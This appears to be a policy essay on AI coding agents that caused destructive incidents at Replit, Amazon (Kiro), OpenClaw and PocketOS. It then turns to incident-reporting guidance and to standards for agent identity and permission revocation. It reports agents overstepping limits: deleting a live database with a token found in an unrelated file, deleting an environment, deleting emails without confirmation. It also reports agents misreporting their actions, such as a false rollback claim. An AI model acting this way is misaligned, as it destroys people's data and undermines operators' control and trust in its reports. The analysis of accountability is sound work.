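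Claude Code has the same weakness, and the remedy here is also an approval rule outside the conversation. OpenClaw's developers could have built one, along with a stop button that works from a phone. Yue could have given the agent narrower access to her mailbox. She blamed no one else and wrote, "Maybe I missed something". PC Gamer attributed the episode to "a rookie error" in its headline. The agent promised in the chat that it wouldn't happen again, but such a promise doesn't change any settings.

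### A token for domain names that could delete a database

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and stores its data with Railway, a hosting company. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held PocketOS's live database. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a single deletion request.

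PocketOS's founder says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026) that the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the deletion erased them too. The newest copy PocketOS could recover without help was three months old.

Crane blames "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", meaning Cursor and Railway. His company had created the token only to add and remove domain names. In a passage that The Daily WTF quotes, he says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. He also objects that Railway asked for no confirmation, such as typing "DELETE". Typing a word might not have helped, since an agent can do that as easily as a person can. A confirmation sent to somebody's phone would have been harder for an agent to answer.

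Other people blamed Crane. Goudet Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, accuses him of shifting responsibility for his own decisions onto software. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on digital security, attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to live systems.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had "evals for this", according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026). But an evaluation measures how an agent behaves in a test and doesn't stop a valid token from working. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, later explained that customers who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but that when software sent the same command through the API, Railway carried it out immediately and irreversibly.

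Railway designed the API that way because customers' automated scripts rely on it to carry out their requests, and a confirmation step would have broken many of those scripts. Delaying the final erasure breaks very little, because the script still gets an immediate response. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to the API. It has also delayed the deletion of backups and is improving how customers choose what a token can do, according to a summary by daily.dev. Its new MCP server for agents uses short-lived tokens instead of long-lived ones stored on disk.

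### A deleted environment at Amazon

In December 2025, AWS customers in one region of mainland China lost Cost Explorer, which tracks their spending, for about 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and Amazon has not published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

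Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, that no customer asked about it, and that a second outage reported by the newspaper never happened. It argues that the same wrong setting could have caused trouble with any tool or with manual work. Amazon doesn't mention the deletion in its statement.

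Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026). But it was working with its operator's permissions, which were broader than anyone expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, among other safeguards.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Limit that was missing or failed | Who could have supplied it | Whom people blamed | What changed |
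|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent kept its access to the live database | Replit | Lemkin blamed Replit; its chief executive apologised and a spokesperson cited hallucinations | Replit promised to separate the agent from live systems |
| Kiro, December 2025 | A role allowed too much, and the usual two sign-offs did not stop the change | Amazon, as developer, deployer and tool provider | Amazon blamed user error; the newspaper's sources pointed to Kiro | Amazon required peer review for access to live systems |
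| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The agent lost the instruction to confirm, and Yue could not stop it by phone | OpenClaw's developers; Yue, by granting less access | Yue suspected her own setup | The agent promised to behave |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The token had too much power, the API deleted at once, and the backups were in the same volume | Railway; Cursor's developer; PocketOS | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; critics blamed Crane | Railway made API deletions reversible for 48 hours |

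Each incident needed several things to go wrong. The agent had too much access, it used that access destructively, and then somebody had to be able to undo the damage or not. The chance of a lasting loss is the product of three probabilities:

P(loss) = P(access) × P(destructive action | access) × P(no recovery | destructive action)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has too much access in one task out of 10, misuses it in one out of 100 of those tasks, and permanently deletes data in half of the cases of misuse. One task in 2,000 then ends in permanent data loss. If the hosting company makes nine in ten of those deletions reversible, the rate falls to one in 20,000, even if the customer and the model behave exactly as before.

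Deployers and users mostly influence the first of these probabilities, and agent developers mostly influence the second. Tool providers influence the last one, but they have received little attention in arguments about who should be responsible for agents. Replit's customer lost nothing permanently because Replit kept checkpoints. Railway had already built the 48-hour window that would have protected PocketOS, and only had to apply it to the API. By the principle of the cheapest preventer, Railway should be responsible for that part of the loss, whatever PocketOS did wrong with its token.

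### When a wrong setting is the user's fault

Amazon may well be right that a wrong setting made the outage possible. But whether the user is to blame for a setting depends on whether they could tell what it allowed and whether the product offered a safer choice at reasonable effort. Both were true for Deep Root Analytics, so it was fairly to blame under the cloud industry's shared-responsibility model for exposing its voter records.

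Crane could not have prevented the harm. The Daily WTF, although generally critical of him, explains that Railway offered only a handful of token scopes. The narrowest still allowed any action within one environment, so a customer who wanted a script to change domain settings on a live system had to create a token that could also delete that system's data. Reading all the documentation would not have given the customer a narrower option, so the token's excess power was Railway's fault.

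PocketOS made mistakes too. It left a key in a file that its agent could read, and a software company knows to protect any key, even one that seems to control very little. It also had no recent copy of its data outside Railway, whose documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane complains that the warning was buried, but keeping a second copy elsewhere is ordinary practice, and it would have limited the damage from a fire or a dishonest employee as well.

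Amazon's case is harder to judge because there is little public evidence. An AWS spokesperson said that users configure what Kiro may do and that by default it "requests authorization before taking any action", according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If so, somebody either approved the deletion, perhaps with the little attention people give to frequent prompts, or had disabled the default. Both would count as human error, but neither explains why one person's error was enough to take a service down for 13 hours. Amazon's remedy was to require a second person, a change only the organisation could make.

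Amazon's comparison with manual work is also incomplete. A person with the same excessive permissions could have deleted the environment, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a system customers were using. If an agent is less likely to stop before doing so, the same wrong setting is more dangerous, and the agent's developer has to account for that in the default settings.

Attributing the incident to "user error" makes little practical difference to Amazon because the user was its own engineer. Amazon built the agent, deployed it and ran the service, so it bore the loss either way. If the engineer had worked for a customer, "user error" would have meant that the customer bore the loss.

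Lemkin and Yue wrote their limits in plain language, and they trusted the agents because the agents usually followed such instructions. Neither chose a wrong setting. A product that invites people to direct it in ordinary sentences will predictably lead them to mistake an instruction for a control, and Yue's experience suggests that expertise doesn't prevent this. It seems fairer to expect the developer either to enforce an instruction such as "confirm before acting" or to tell the user that the product can't enforce it.

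An investigator's choice of label can assign responsibility before all the causes have been considered. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, presented slides on an analysis of 169 AI incidents. The slides list "user error" among the unintentional causes, alongside "opaqueness" and "unauthorized decisions". All three fit the PocketOS deletion. PocketOS left the key unsecured, Railway didn't make clear what the key could do, and the agent used it without permission. A database that allowed only one cause per incident would omit two of these.

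### What these reports leave out

Four incidents can't show how often agents cause harm. That would require knowing how many tasks agents carried out and how many went wrong, including cases nobody made public. The agents involved also date from July 2025 to April 2026, and newer models may make different mistakes.

These cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they were. Lemkin was already posting daily about his experiment. Yue had only "a modest number of followers" (Fortune, 2026), but a safety researcher losing control of an agent is newsworthy. The Amazon outage became public two months after it happened, because employees talked to a newspaper. An office manager whose agent deleted a week of mail would probably tell only her employer.

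Most of these accounts also came from people or companies with something to protect. Crane had to explain the loss to his own customers. Railway and Amazon sell the services that failed, and the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources whose motives readers can't assess. This doesn't make their accounts false. Amazon, for example, knows far more about its access controls than the newspaper does, but it also has more reason to be selective about which facts it releases.

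Some of the evidence comes from the agents. Crane published what he called the agent's confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to take the details with a grain of salt, because some of them came from the chatbot. Goudet Alvim says that an agent can no more confess than "a beetle walking on a keyboard". Tom's Hardware quotes Replit's agent as saying it had "panicked", but that statement deserves no more trust than the agent's incorrect claim about the rollback.

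Incident reports can leave even basic facts uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry describes an agent that "tried to" delete her emails, whereas she told the agent that it had been deleting them. Whether the agent deleted any emails greatly affects how serious the harm was, though it has little bearing on who should have prevented it.

The largest omission from incident reports is harm that was prevented. Railway's 48-hour window may have let many customers recover volumes they deleted on the website by mistake, but people who click "undo" rarely write a post about it. Suppose one control stops 99 of 100 dangerous actions and another stops none. If newspapers report one failure of each, the two controls look equally bad. Incident reports are therefore useful for finding gaps in protection, such as the difference between Railway's website and its API, but they are poor evidence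 of which control protects people best.

### Who should write the report

The PocketOS case is the easiest of the four to understand because both sides published accounts. Crane described where the token came from and what his company believed the token could do. Railway described how its API handled the request and how its website handled such requests differently. Either account alone would have supported a simpler but less accurate conclusion. In the Amazon case, the public has a newspaper's anonymous sources and the company's denial, with no document to help decide between them.

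In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers should base rules for reporting cyber incidents on the public purpose each report serves. For AI agents, this would mean different reports for different readers. Engineers at other companies need the technical sequence of events quickly. Someone whose data disappeared needs to know what is gone and whom to contact, and a court needs to know who controlled which setting.

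*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments for learning and prevention, while incident reporting is formal notice to a government body. A company might share a mistake freely with its peers but hesitate to include it in a formal notice that a regulator could use against it, so one channel can't easily serve both purposes.

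A useful report also depends on preparation before the incident. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, advised the workshop's participants to list every role, key and token that software uses, and to decide in advance what they could shut off without breaking a live service. PocketOS could have found its forgotten token that way, but it would also have had to record what the token could actually do, because an entry reading "domain names" would have made the token look safe.

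### The October 2026 key practices

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary US guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) where NIST's earlier documents used "AI". Raunak and Cihon's slides for the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (2026), still used the older term. The guidance also covers existing systems, since its definition of an SI agent includes a generative model with software that gives it tools.

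The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The policies can be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anybody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

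Three of the four cases fit the definition of a control incident fairly easily. Lemkin had forbidden changes, Yue had required confirmation, and nobody had asked Cursor to delete a live database. The Amazon outage would fit if Kiro chose the deletion itself, as the newspaper's sources say. Amazon's explanation wouldn't exclude it, because the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". Under this definition, an event can be both a user's error and a control incident.

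The definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, because the agencies treat an action directed by an attacker as instructed. If hidden text in an email told the office manager's agent to forward a customer's letter, that would be a cybersecurity problem and not primarily a control incident. The agencies have reason to separate the two, since an agent that obeys an attacker may need a different repair from one that exceeds its task. But the customer would see no difference, and an organisation that counted only control incidents would miss many failures users fear.

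The near-miss category could supply some of the information missing from public reports. If a permission rule stops an agent from using an all-powerful token it has found, the organisation can record the event and learn which control worked. The agencies ask organisations to set criteria and severity scores for near-misses as well as incidents. These matter because a busy agent may have hundreds of actions blocked a day, most of them trivial.

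The guidance contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Several of the preparations match limits missing in the four cases. Organisations should give an agent only the access its task requires and build ways to stop it rapidly. They should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Anyone who accepts this advice can hardly explain an outage fully by pointing to a single wrong permission.

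For the reporting stage, the agencies recommend coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. As part of preparation, they also recommend setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Amazon's handling of the Kiro outage shows the limits of voluntary guidance. A company that keeps its internal report private and answers only when a newspaper asks would fall short of the advice to share information publicly, but it would face no penalty under the guidance.

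The agencies wrote primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The OpenAI tests behind California's lawsuit were evaluations of this kind. The agencies say the practices "may also apply" to deployers, which only weakly suggests that they apply to a company like PocketOS, and even more weakly that they apply to the twelve-person firm.

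NSA (2026) announced the guidance in broader terms, encouraging every organisation that uses SI to adopt the practices and describing a control incident as an action with real-world impact "outside of the user's intent". The guidance itself refers to the limits that the operator imposed, so a user and an operator can disagree about what counts as an incident. If a firm's settings let an agent create mail filters and it creates one that the office manager never wanted, it has gone against her intent without breaking any explicit operator rule, and she would call that an incident even though her employer might not.

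### Unsettled duties and people outside the contract

NIST returned to the division of duties in November, when its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621, a summary of the May workshop. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups took part in the workshop. The report covers attacks on SI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so it is wider in scope than the key practices.

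NIST lists clarifying "coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users" as work still to do. It also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents, and to do more on collecting evidence and sharing information. The list comes from a wide group of practitioners, so it is good evidence that existing guidance leaves these responsibilities unclear, but it doesn't show that the participants agreed on how to divide them. The summary does not name tool providers, although a tool provider made the most effective repair in the PocketOS case.

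In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do recommend coordinating with affected parties and accepting their reports, but those recommendations are addressed to the organisation that ran the agent, and victims can't compel it to follow them.

The experience of PocketOS's customers supports the objection. These car-rental businesses lost the use of their software because an agent they had not chosen acted on a host they may never have heard of. PocketOS was the deployer, so the guidance only "may" apply to it. Cursor and Railway had no obvious reason to contact PocketOS's customers and might not have known who they were. Clerks with customers at the desk needed to know which bookings were missing and when they would be restored. Only PocketOS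 could tell them, and it had just lost its own records.

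## Why a common standard is slow to come

Cursor, Railway and PocketOS each had part of the record of one deletion, but there was no common format for combining the parts. A company that runs agents from several vendors has the same problem with permissions. In early 2026, Forrester traced this problem to three gaps: incomplete conventions for recording what agents do, no portable description of an agent's identity and permissions, and no shared format for platforms to notify one another of policy changes. Forrester considers the identity gap the most serious, because a record or a policy change has to refer to an agent by a name that every platform recognises.

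### One withdrawn permission on two platforms

Suppose a wholesaler uses vendor A's platform to run an agent that reads invoices. The agent pays small bills itself and passes larger ones to a payment agent on vendor B's platform. After a forged invoice gets through, the finance director decides that the invoice agent may no longer make or trigger payments. She revokes that permission in vendor A's console.

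The change works on A's platform, and the invoice agent loses its payment tool. But vendor B isn't notified. The payment agent has its own account with B, and nobody has changed that account's permissions, so it keeps paying whatever the invoice agent sends.

To carry the order further, A's software would have to identify the agent in a form that B's software can match. A lists the agent in its own registry, while B may have it on record only as the holder of an access token. The two platforms would also need a shared definition of "payments". One switch on A's platform might correspond to three permissions on B's, for adding a payee, scheduling a payment and releasing the money. Someone at the wholesaler has to write that mapping and revise it whenever either vendor changes its product.

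| Where the order has to arrive | What happens there | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A's permission settings | The invoice agent can no longer pay | Nothing |
| B's payment agent | It still pays bills that the invoice agent sends | A shared identity for the invoice agent and a format for the order |
| The software in which developers build the invoice agent | The next version may include the payment tool again | A format for the order |
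| The wholesaler's records | They show the payments but not that the director had forbidden them | A standard way to record which policy applied |

The finance director could cancel the token that the invoice agent uses on B's platform. This would stop the payments, but it would also prevent the agent from checking whether a supplier had been paid.

Connectors written by hand become expensive as the number of products grows. If each of c control planes has to govern agents on each of p platforms, the industry needs up to

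c × p

connectors, whereas with a shared format each product needs only one, or c + p in all. For six control planes and ten platforms, that is 60 connectors against 16.

### Records whose field names still change

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programmers a common way to record what their software does. Its basic record, a span, describes one operation, with a start, an end and named details. The project's conventions for generative AI supply names for creating an agent, invoking it, planning and using a tool (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Related conventions let a record continue from the agent into an MCP server. If the invoice agent paid a bill, the record would contain an "execute_tool" span with the name of the payment tool.

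Forrester complained that these conventions were still experimental and left out much of the information a control plane needs. The first complaint still holds. In May, Greptime (2026), a database vendor, found no public timetable for a stable version, although it thought the core concepts had settled. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 so that they could develop independently, and by 21 August it had published no official release there. On 4 December, Holloran (2026) reported in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in the repository was still marked "Development", which means that names can change.

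Even with stable names, vendors can use the same word for different things. Holloran's example is "input tokens", the units of text for which model suppliers charge. OpenAI's count includes text that it has cached from earlier requests, while Anthropic's leaves it out. The convention asks for the total, so a program that records Anthropic's figures has to calculate

input tokens = uncached + read from cache + written to cache

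Without that step, a 10,000-token request with 9,000 tokens read from the cache would appear as 10,000 tokens for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic. Vendors that differ over a simple count can easily disagree about what "make payments" includes.

By default, the records also omit details an investigator would want. The conventions make the content of prompts and the arguments of tool calls optional. The wholesaler's record might show that the payment tool ran at 10.14 but not whom it paid. Holloran defends this default because prompts contain personal data and a company that stores such records may protect them less well than the customer protects its own database. The wholesaler can choose to record the details, but Wang advises companies to decide first who may read them and how long to keep them.

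A stable release would not resolve Forrester's second complaint. The conventions Forrester examined had no standard way to record an agent's identity as defined by its permissions, or to match records from different orchestration platforms. The link into MCP servers helps match these records when both sides use it. The gap has narrowed since the spring, but the finance director would still have to work out for herself which payments broke her rule.

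### An identity that stays behind

Forrester's definition of an agent's "identity" includes its name, the model it runs on, the tools it can call, its permissions, its cost ceiling and the constraints on its behaviour. All of this should travel with the agent from the software where a developer builds it to the platform where it runs.

Existing systems provide parts of a common standard. Google's Agent2Agent protocol uses "agent cards" that describe what an agent can do, and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol uses manifests for a similar purpose. Microsoft has a working registry of agents, but it is inside Microsoft's own identity system. Forrester thinks decentralised identifiers come closest to a portable identity. These identifiers, standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), let an agent prove its identity with a cryptographic key. So far, adopters have used them mostly between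 organisations and seldom within one.

Companies can already do more than this suggests for agents they run themselves. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, argues that many uses of agents fit existing standards. One is OAuth, which lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. Another is SPIFFE, which gives a running program an identity it can prove. With such standards, a company can issue tokens that expire quickly, allow only certain actions and work with only one service.

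Among newer specifications, Rich Authorization Requests let software ask for permission in much finer detail than a broad scope such as "payments". Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the original authority along a chain of agents and reduce it at each handover. If both vendors supported these, the payment agent could detect that a request had started with an agent that is not allowed to make payments. The vendors would still have to agree on a vocabulary, because Rich Authorization Requests let each service define its own terms for permissions.

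The pensioner with the shopping agent gets much less from these standards. A shop has almost no control over the identity of her agent, and if she has given it her password, the shop may be unable to tell her and the agent apart. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but Fisher and Galluzzo say this work is at an early stage. They add that the secure method will have to be easy, or people will keep sharing passwords.

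The remaining work for companies' own agents is mostly to combine existing standards and get vendors to support them. Some of the standards needed for consumer agents do not exist yet.

### A format for the order itself

Forrester describes three kinds of message that platforms would have to exchange. A control plane would send out policy changes, such as the finance director's. A platform that detected an agent behaving unusually would send back a warning, so that the control plane could slow or suspend the agent. The software that builds agents would publish a statement of each agent's model, tools, permissions and constraints whenever a developer released a new version.

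AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, offers a way round part of this problem by standardising how a program asks an outside decision point whether an action is allowed. If both vendors' platforms checked with the wholesaler's own decision point before every payment, the finance director could change one rule there instead of sending the order to each platform. Both would get the new answer the next time they asked.

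But AuthZEN helps only if B's platform sends a request that says the bill came from the invoice agent. If the payment agent sends a request only on its own behalf, it will be approved. AuthZEN also doesn't prevent the invoice agent's next version from including the payment tool. Fisher and Galluzzo mention AuthZEN as a promising development, but the standards they survey include no common format for policy changes. This gap has narrowed the least of the three.

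### Who is working on standards

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative helps industry write technical standards, supports open protocols and funds research on security and identity (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST also started an identity project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds model systems from products already on sale. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public what data should make up an agent's identity and how companies should revoke its keys.

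The table compares these two efforts with those of OpenTelemetry, of the Agentic AI Foundation, which governs MCP, and of a W3C community group.

| Effort | Who takes part | Output by early December 2026 | Is it binding? | What it offers end users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST, the National Science Foundation and other agencies; companies and the public through comments | A request for information and a programme of listening sessions | No | Research on security tests that could help consumers compare agents |
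| NIST's identity project | NIST staff; respondents from across industry | A concept paper and posts in August and October | No | A discussion of approval fatigue, but no standard |
| OpenTelemetry | Open-source contributors, including vendors' engineers | Conventions still in development | No | Nothing directly; the records are for engineers |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Technology companies, under the Linux Foundation | MCP, which many products already use | Only in the sense that software must follow it to connect | A warning against asking users for sensitive information through MCP |
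| W3C AI Agent Protocol Community Group | Anyone who joins | Work towards web standards for communication between agents | No | No rules for permission screens |

NIST's identity project has attracted plenty of interest but moved slowly. Its concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for 10 November. Nine months after the concept paper, the abstract still describes the demonstration as "planned". *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second post in the series, appeared in October. Such posts can help designers, but vendors can't certify their products against them.

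The project also has a narrow scope. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it isn't aimed at agents from untrusted sources outside an organisation, although NIST may add them later. The project therefore offers little for now to a shop deciding whether to trust the pensioner's agent.

Forrester reports that the W3C community group is aiming for official web standards in 2026 or 2027, but a standard could be further off. A community group can publish only reports, so one of the W3C's working groups would have to take up the drafts and carry them through a longer process.

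None of these efforts would require a product to show the office manager which limits apply to her agent or who set them. MCP comes closest to the user, because a service can use it to ask her a question during a task, but each agent product decides what she sees. Fisher and Galluzzo write of human approval that "standards may not exist to govern this challenge". They point to model providers' work on "flight plans", which a user approves before the agent starts and which could reduce the number of prompts.

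### Six explanations for the delay

People who disagree about what a control plane includes will find it hard to write a standard for one. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026), a reply to NIST from the password-manager company 1Password, argues that even agent identity is a set of problems. Basic vocabulary is also unsettled. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft terminology for attacks on agents and their remedies, with comments open until 18 December. But MCP spread while people were still arguing over what counts as an agent, because its users had to agree only on how software lists and calls tools. Disagreement over definitions is therefore a good explanation for the lack of a standard for the whole control plane, but not for the lack of a common way to say "this agent may no longer pay".

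Vendors' commercial interests better explain why a common standard is slow to come. A common way to call tools makes every vendor's agent more useful. A common format for permissions also makes it easier for customers to replace one vendor's agent with another's, or to govern it from a competitor's control plane, so vendors with large platforms have less to gain from it. Small vendors have more reason to want the format, because they can't expect everyone else to write connectors for their products. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, however. Permissions may be harder to standardise than tool calls, and Forrester attributes the differences among existing protocols to their different purposes, not to competition.

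The speed of change is a better-documented cause of delay. Greptime's history of the OpenTelemetry conventions shows that version 1.41 alone changed how programs name a record of tool use, split the record of an agent's invocation into two kinds and added one for workflows. The next version moved all the AI conventions elsewhere. Each new agent framework also adds work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that fitting one framework to the conventions takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing their plans and code. If the agents can, this cause of delay will shrink. Rapid change was never a strong reason to put off a format for withdrawing permissions, because a payment has an amount, a payee and somebody who authorised it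 whichever model is running.

Companies may also fear that a standard will be used against them. If records had a field for who set each limit, a customer who had lost money could use them as evidence. Even voluntary guidance can have legal weight. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) tells its clients that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but frequently influence regulators' expectations and organisations' purchasing terms. A vendor might reasonably prefer to have no written standard of what a careful vendor does. But a company that has followed a standard can cite it in its defence, as OpenAI might want to do in California. There is little direct evidence on how much this fear matters, and a company that held back for this reason would be unlikely to say so.

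Divided jurisdictions are a bigger obstacle to common duties than to common technology. OAuth works the same way in Singapore and San Francisco, but countries differ on what a company must tell users and who pays when an agent fails, so a vendor that sells everywhere has to satisfy several sets of rules. National rivalry may make agreement harder. One stated aim of NIST's initiative is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which is unlikely to attract Chinese companies, although NIST also works through international standards bodies. Even a single jurisdiction can be slow. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because its own technical standards were late.

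The last explanation is the lack of evidence on which controls work, which is a good reason to delay standards for anything users see. If a standards body had required in 2025 that a person approve every risky command, it would have mandated a control that failed with 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers. In SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt says that testing and simulated attacks have to develop alongside standards. His company sells such tests, but the experiments on approval prompts support him. No experiment is needed, however, to show that a withdrawn permission should stop working on both platforms, so a standards body could standardise the withdrawal message now and leave the design of prompts until there is better evidence.

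### How agreement could come quickly

MCP shows how fast competitors can adopt a common protocol. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support within about six months. In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had co-founded with OpenAI and Block, a payments company. By spring 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits several million times a month, according to Forrester.

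MCP spread partly because one company had published a working design that others could use for free. A tool provider that built one MCP server could reach many agents, and an agent developer that supported MCP gained access to many tools, so each company that joined made the protocol more useful to the rest.

A message for withdrawing permissions could spread in a similar way if somebody added it to MCP, since many agents already reach their tools through the protocol. Vendor B's payment server might then receive the finance director's order by the same route as the invoice agent's requests. But platforms would have less incentive to support the message. Supporting tool calls lets a platform do more for its customers immediately, while supporting the withdrawal of permissions has no visible benefit until something goes wrong.

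Buyers could supply the missing incentive. A bank could refuse to buy an agent unless the vendor showed that a permission withdrawn in one system stopped working in another within, say, 60 seconds. Buyers could require this test without agreeing on a definition of a control plane. Two in five of the vendors that Forrester polled already had customers explicitly asking for a control plane, though those customers were not necessarily asking for a common format. If a few large banks and government departments wrote the same test into their contracts, vendors would have good reason to agree on one way to pass it. The twelve-person firm could never demand this itself, but it would benefit if vendors built the feature into every version of their products.

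Insurers have similar influence because they can charge more or refuse cover when a customer lacks a control. Many cyber insurers began requiring multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) after ransomware claims rose around 2020. To do the same for agents, an insurer would want to know how much a control reduces expected losses, which can't be calculated from public incident reports. Insurers may get better figures from their own claims once they have enough of them.

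Past incidents have led to quick repairs and more advice, but no common format. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour undo window to software requests without waiting for a standard. Repairing its own service was much easier than getting competitors to agree. The US incident guidance that followed the break-in at Hugging Face is voluntary. A large theft across several vendors' platforms might speed up agreement, because no single company could repair the fault alone.

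### The power that card networks have

Card payments have had a common security standard for two decades, mostly without legislation. In the early 2000s, each card network had its own rules for how shops had to protect card numbers. In December 2004 the networks adopted a single standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Five of them, including Visa and Mastercard, founded a council in 2006 to maintain it.

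The networks enforce it through a chain of contracts. Visa, for example, has an agreement with the bank that processes a shop's card payments, and the bank has one with the shop. If the shop doesn't comply, Visa can penalise the bank, which can pass the cost on to the shop. The shop could eventually lose the ability to take cards, which few shops can do without.

This worked because there were few networks, shops depended on them, and the standard covered only the handling of card data. US law also helped indirectly by limiting a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Banks, shops and networks therefore bear most of the cost of fraud and have reason to prevent it.

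The card networks have also used their contracts to divide losses. In October 2015 the main US networks changed their rules for counterfeit cards used in shops. Broadly, the loss now falls on the bank if it hasn't issued a chip card, and on the shop if it can't read the chip. A similar rule for agents could put the loss from an unauthorised payment on whichever platform had failed to act on a withdrawn permission. That would give vendor A a financial reason to send its message and vendor B a financial reason to accept it.

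The comparison also shows how little a standard can guarantee. The retailer Target was certified as compliant in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had stolen some 40 million card numbers from it. The standard also didn't make card security legible to cardholders. Most have never heard of it, and they don't need to, because somebody else pays for the fraud. Reimbursement would also work for a payment stolen through an AI agent, but it can't make a leaked medical letter private again.

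Nobody has this kind of power over agents as a whole, though several companies have it over part of what agents do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply the models for nearly all the leading agents outside China, and could refuse to serve an agent developer that ignored a common rule. But they also sell their own agents, so competing developers might suspect their motives. They would also have difficulty checking compliance, since a model supplier sees the text that goes into and out of its model but not necessarily the payment that follows.

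The Agentic AI Foundation can change MCP, but the protocol is open, and a company can keep using an old version. NIST can't compel anyone to adopt a standard. A government can set conditions for what it buys, but this would influence the large vendors more than a start-up that sells shopping agents to pensioners.

Card networks could set rules for agents that pay by card, and Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for such payments in 2025. The networks could require shops to get proof of what the customer had allowed, including the pensioner's $50 limit, before accepting an agent's order. Their contracts wouldn't cover the electrician's invoice if the firm paid it by bank transfer.

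The company that hosts a user's email is the nearest equivalent to a card network. Google already requires outside software to pass a review before it gets wide access to Gmail. It could also require agents, for example, to stop within a minute when a user withdraws permission and to label every filter they create. The office manager could then see what Claude had changed in her mailbox, even if Anthropic didn't show her. But Google sells its own agent, Gemini, and competitors would accuse it of using security to hold them back unless it accepted the same conditions for Gemini.
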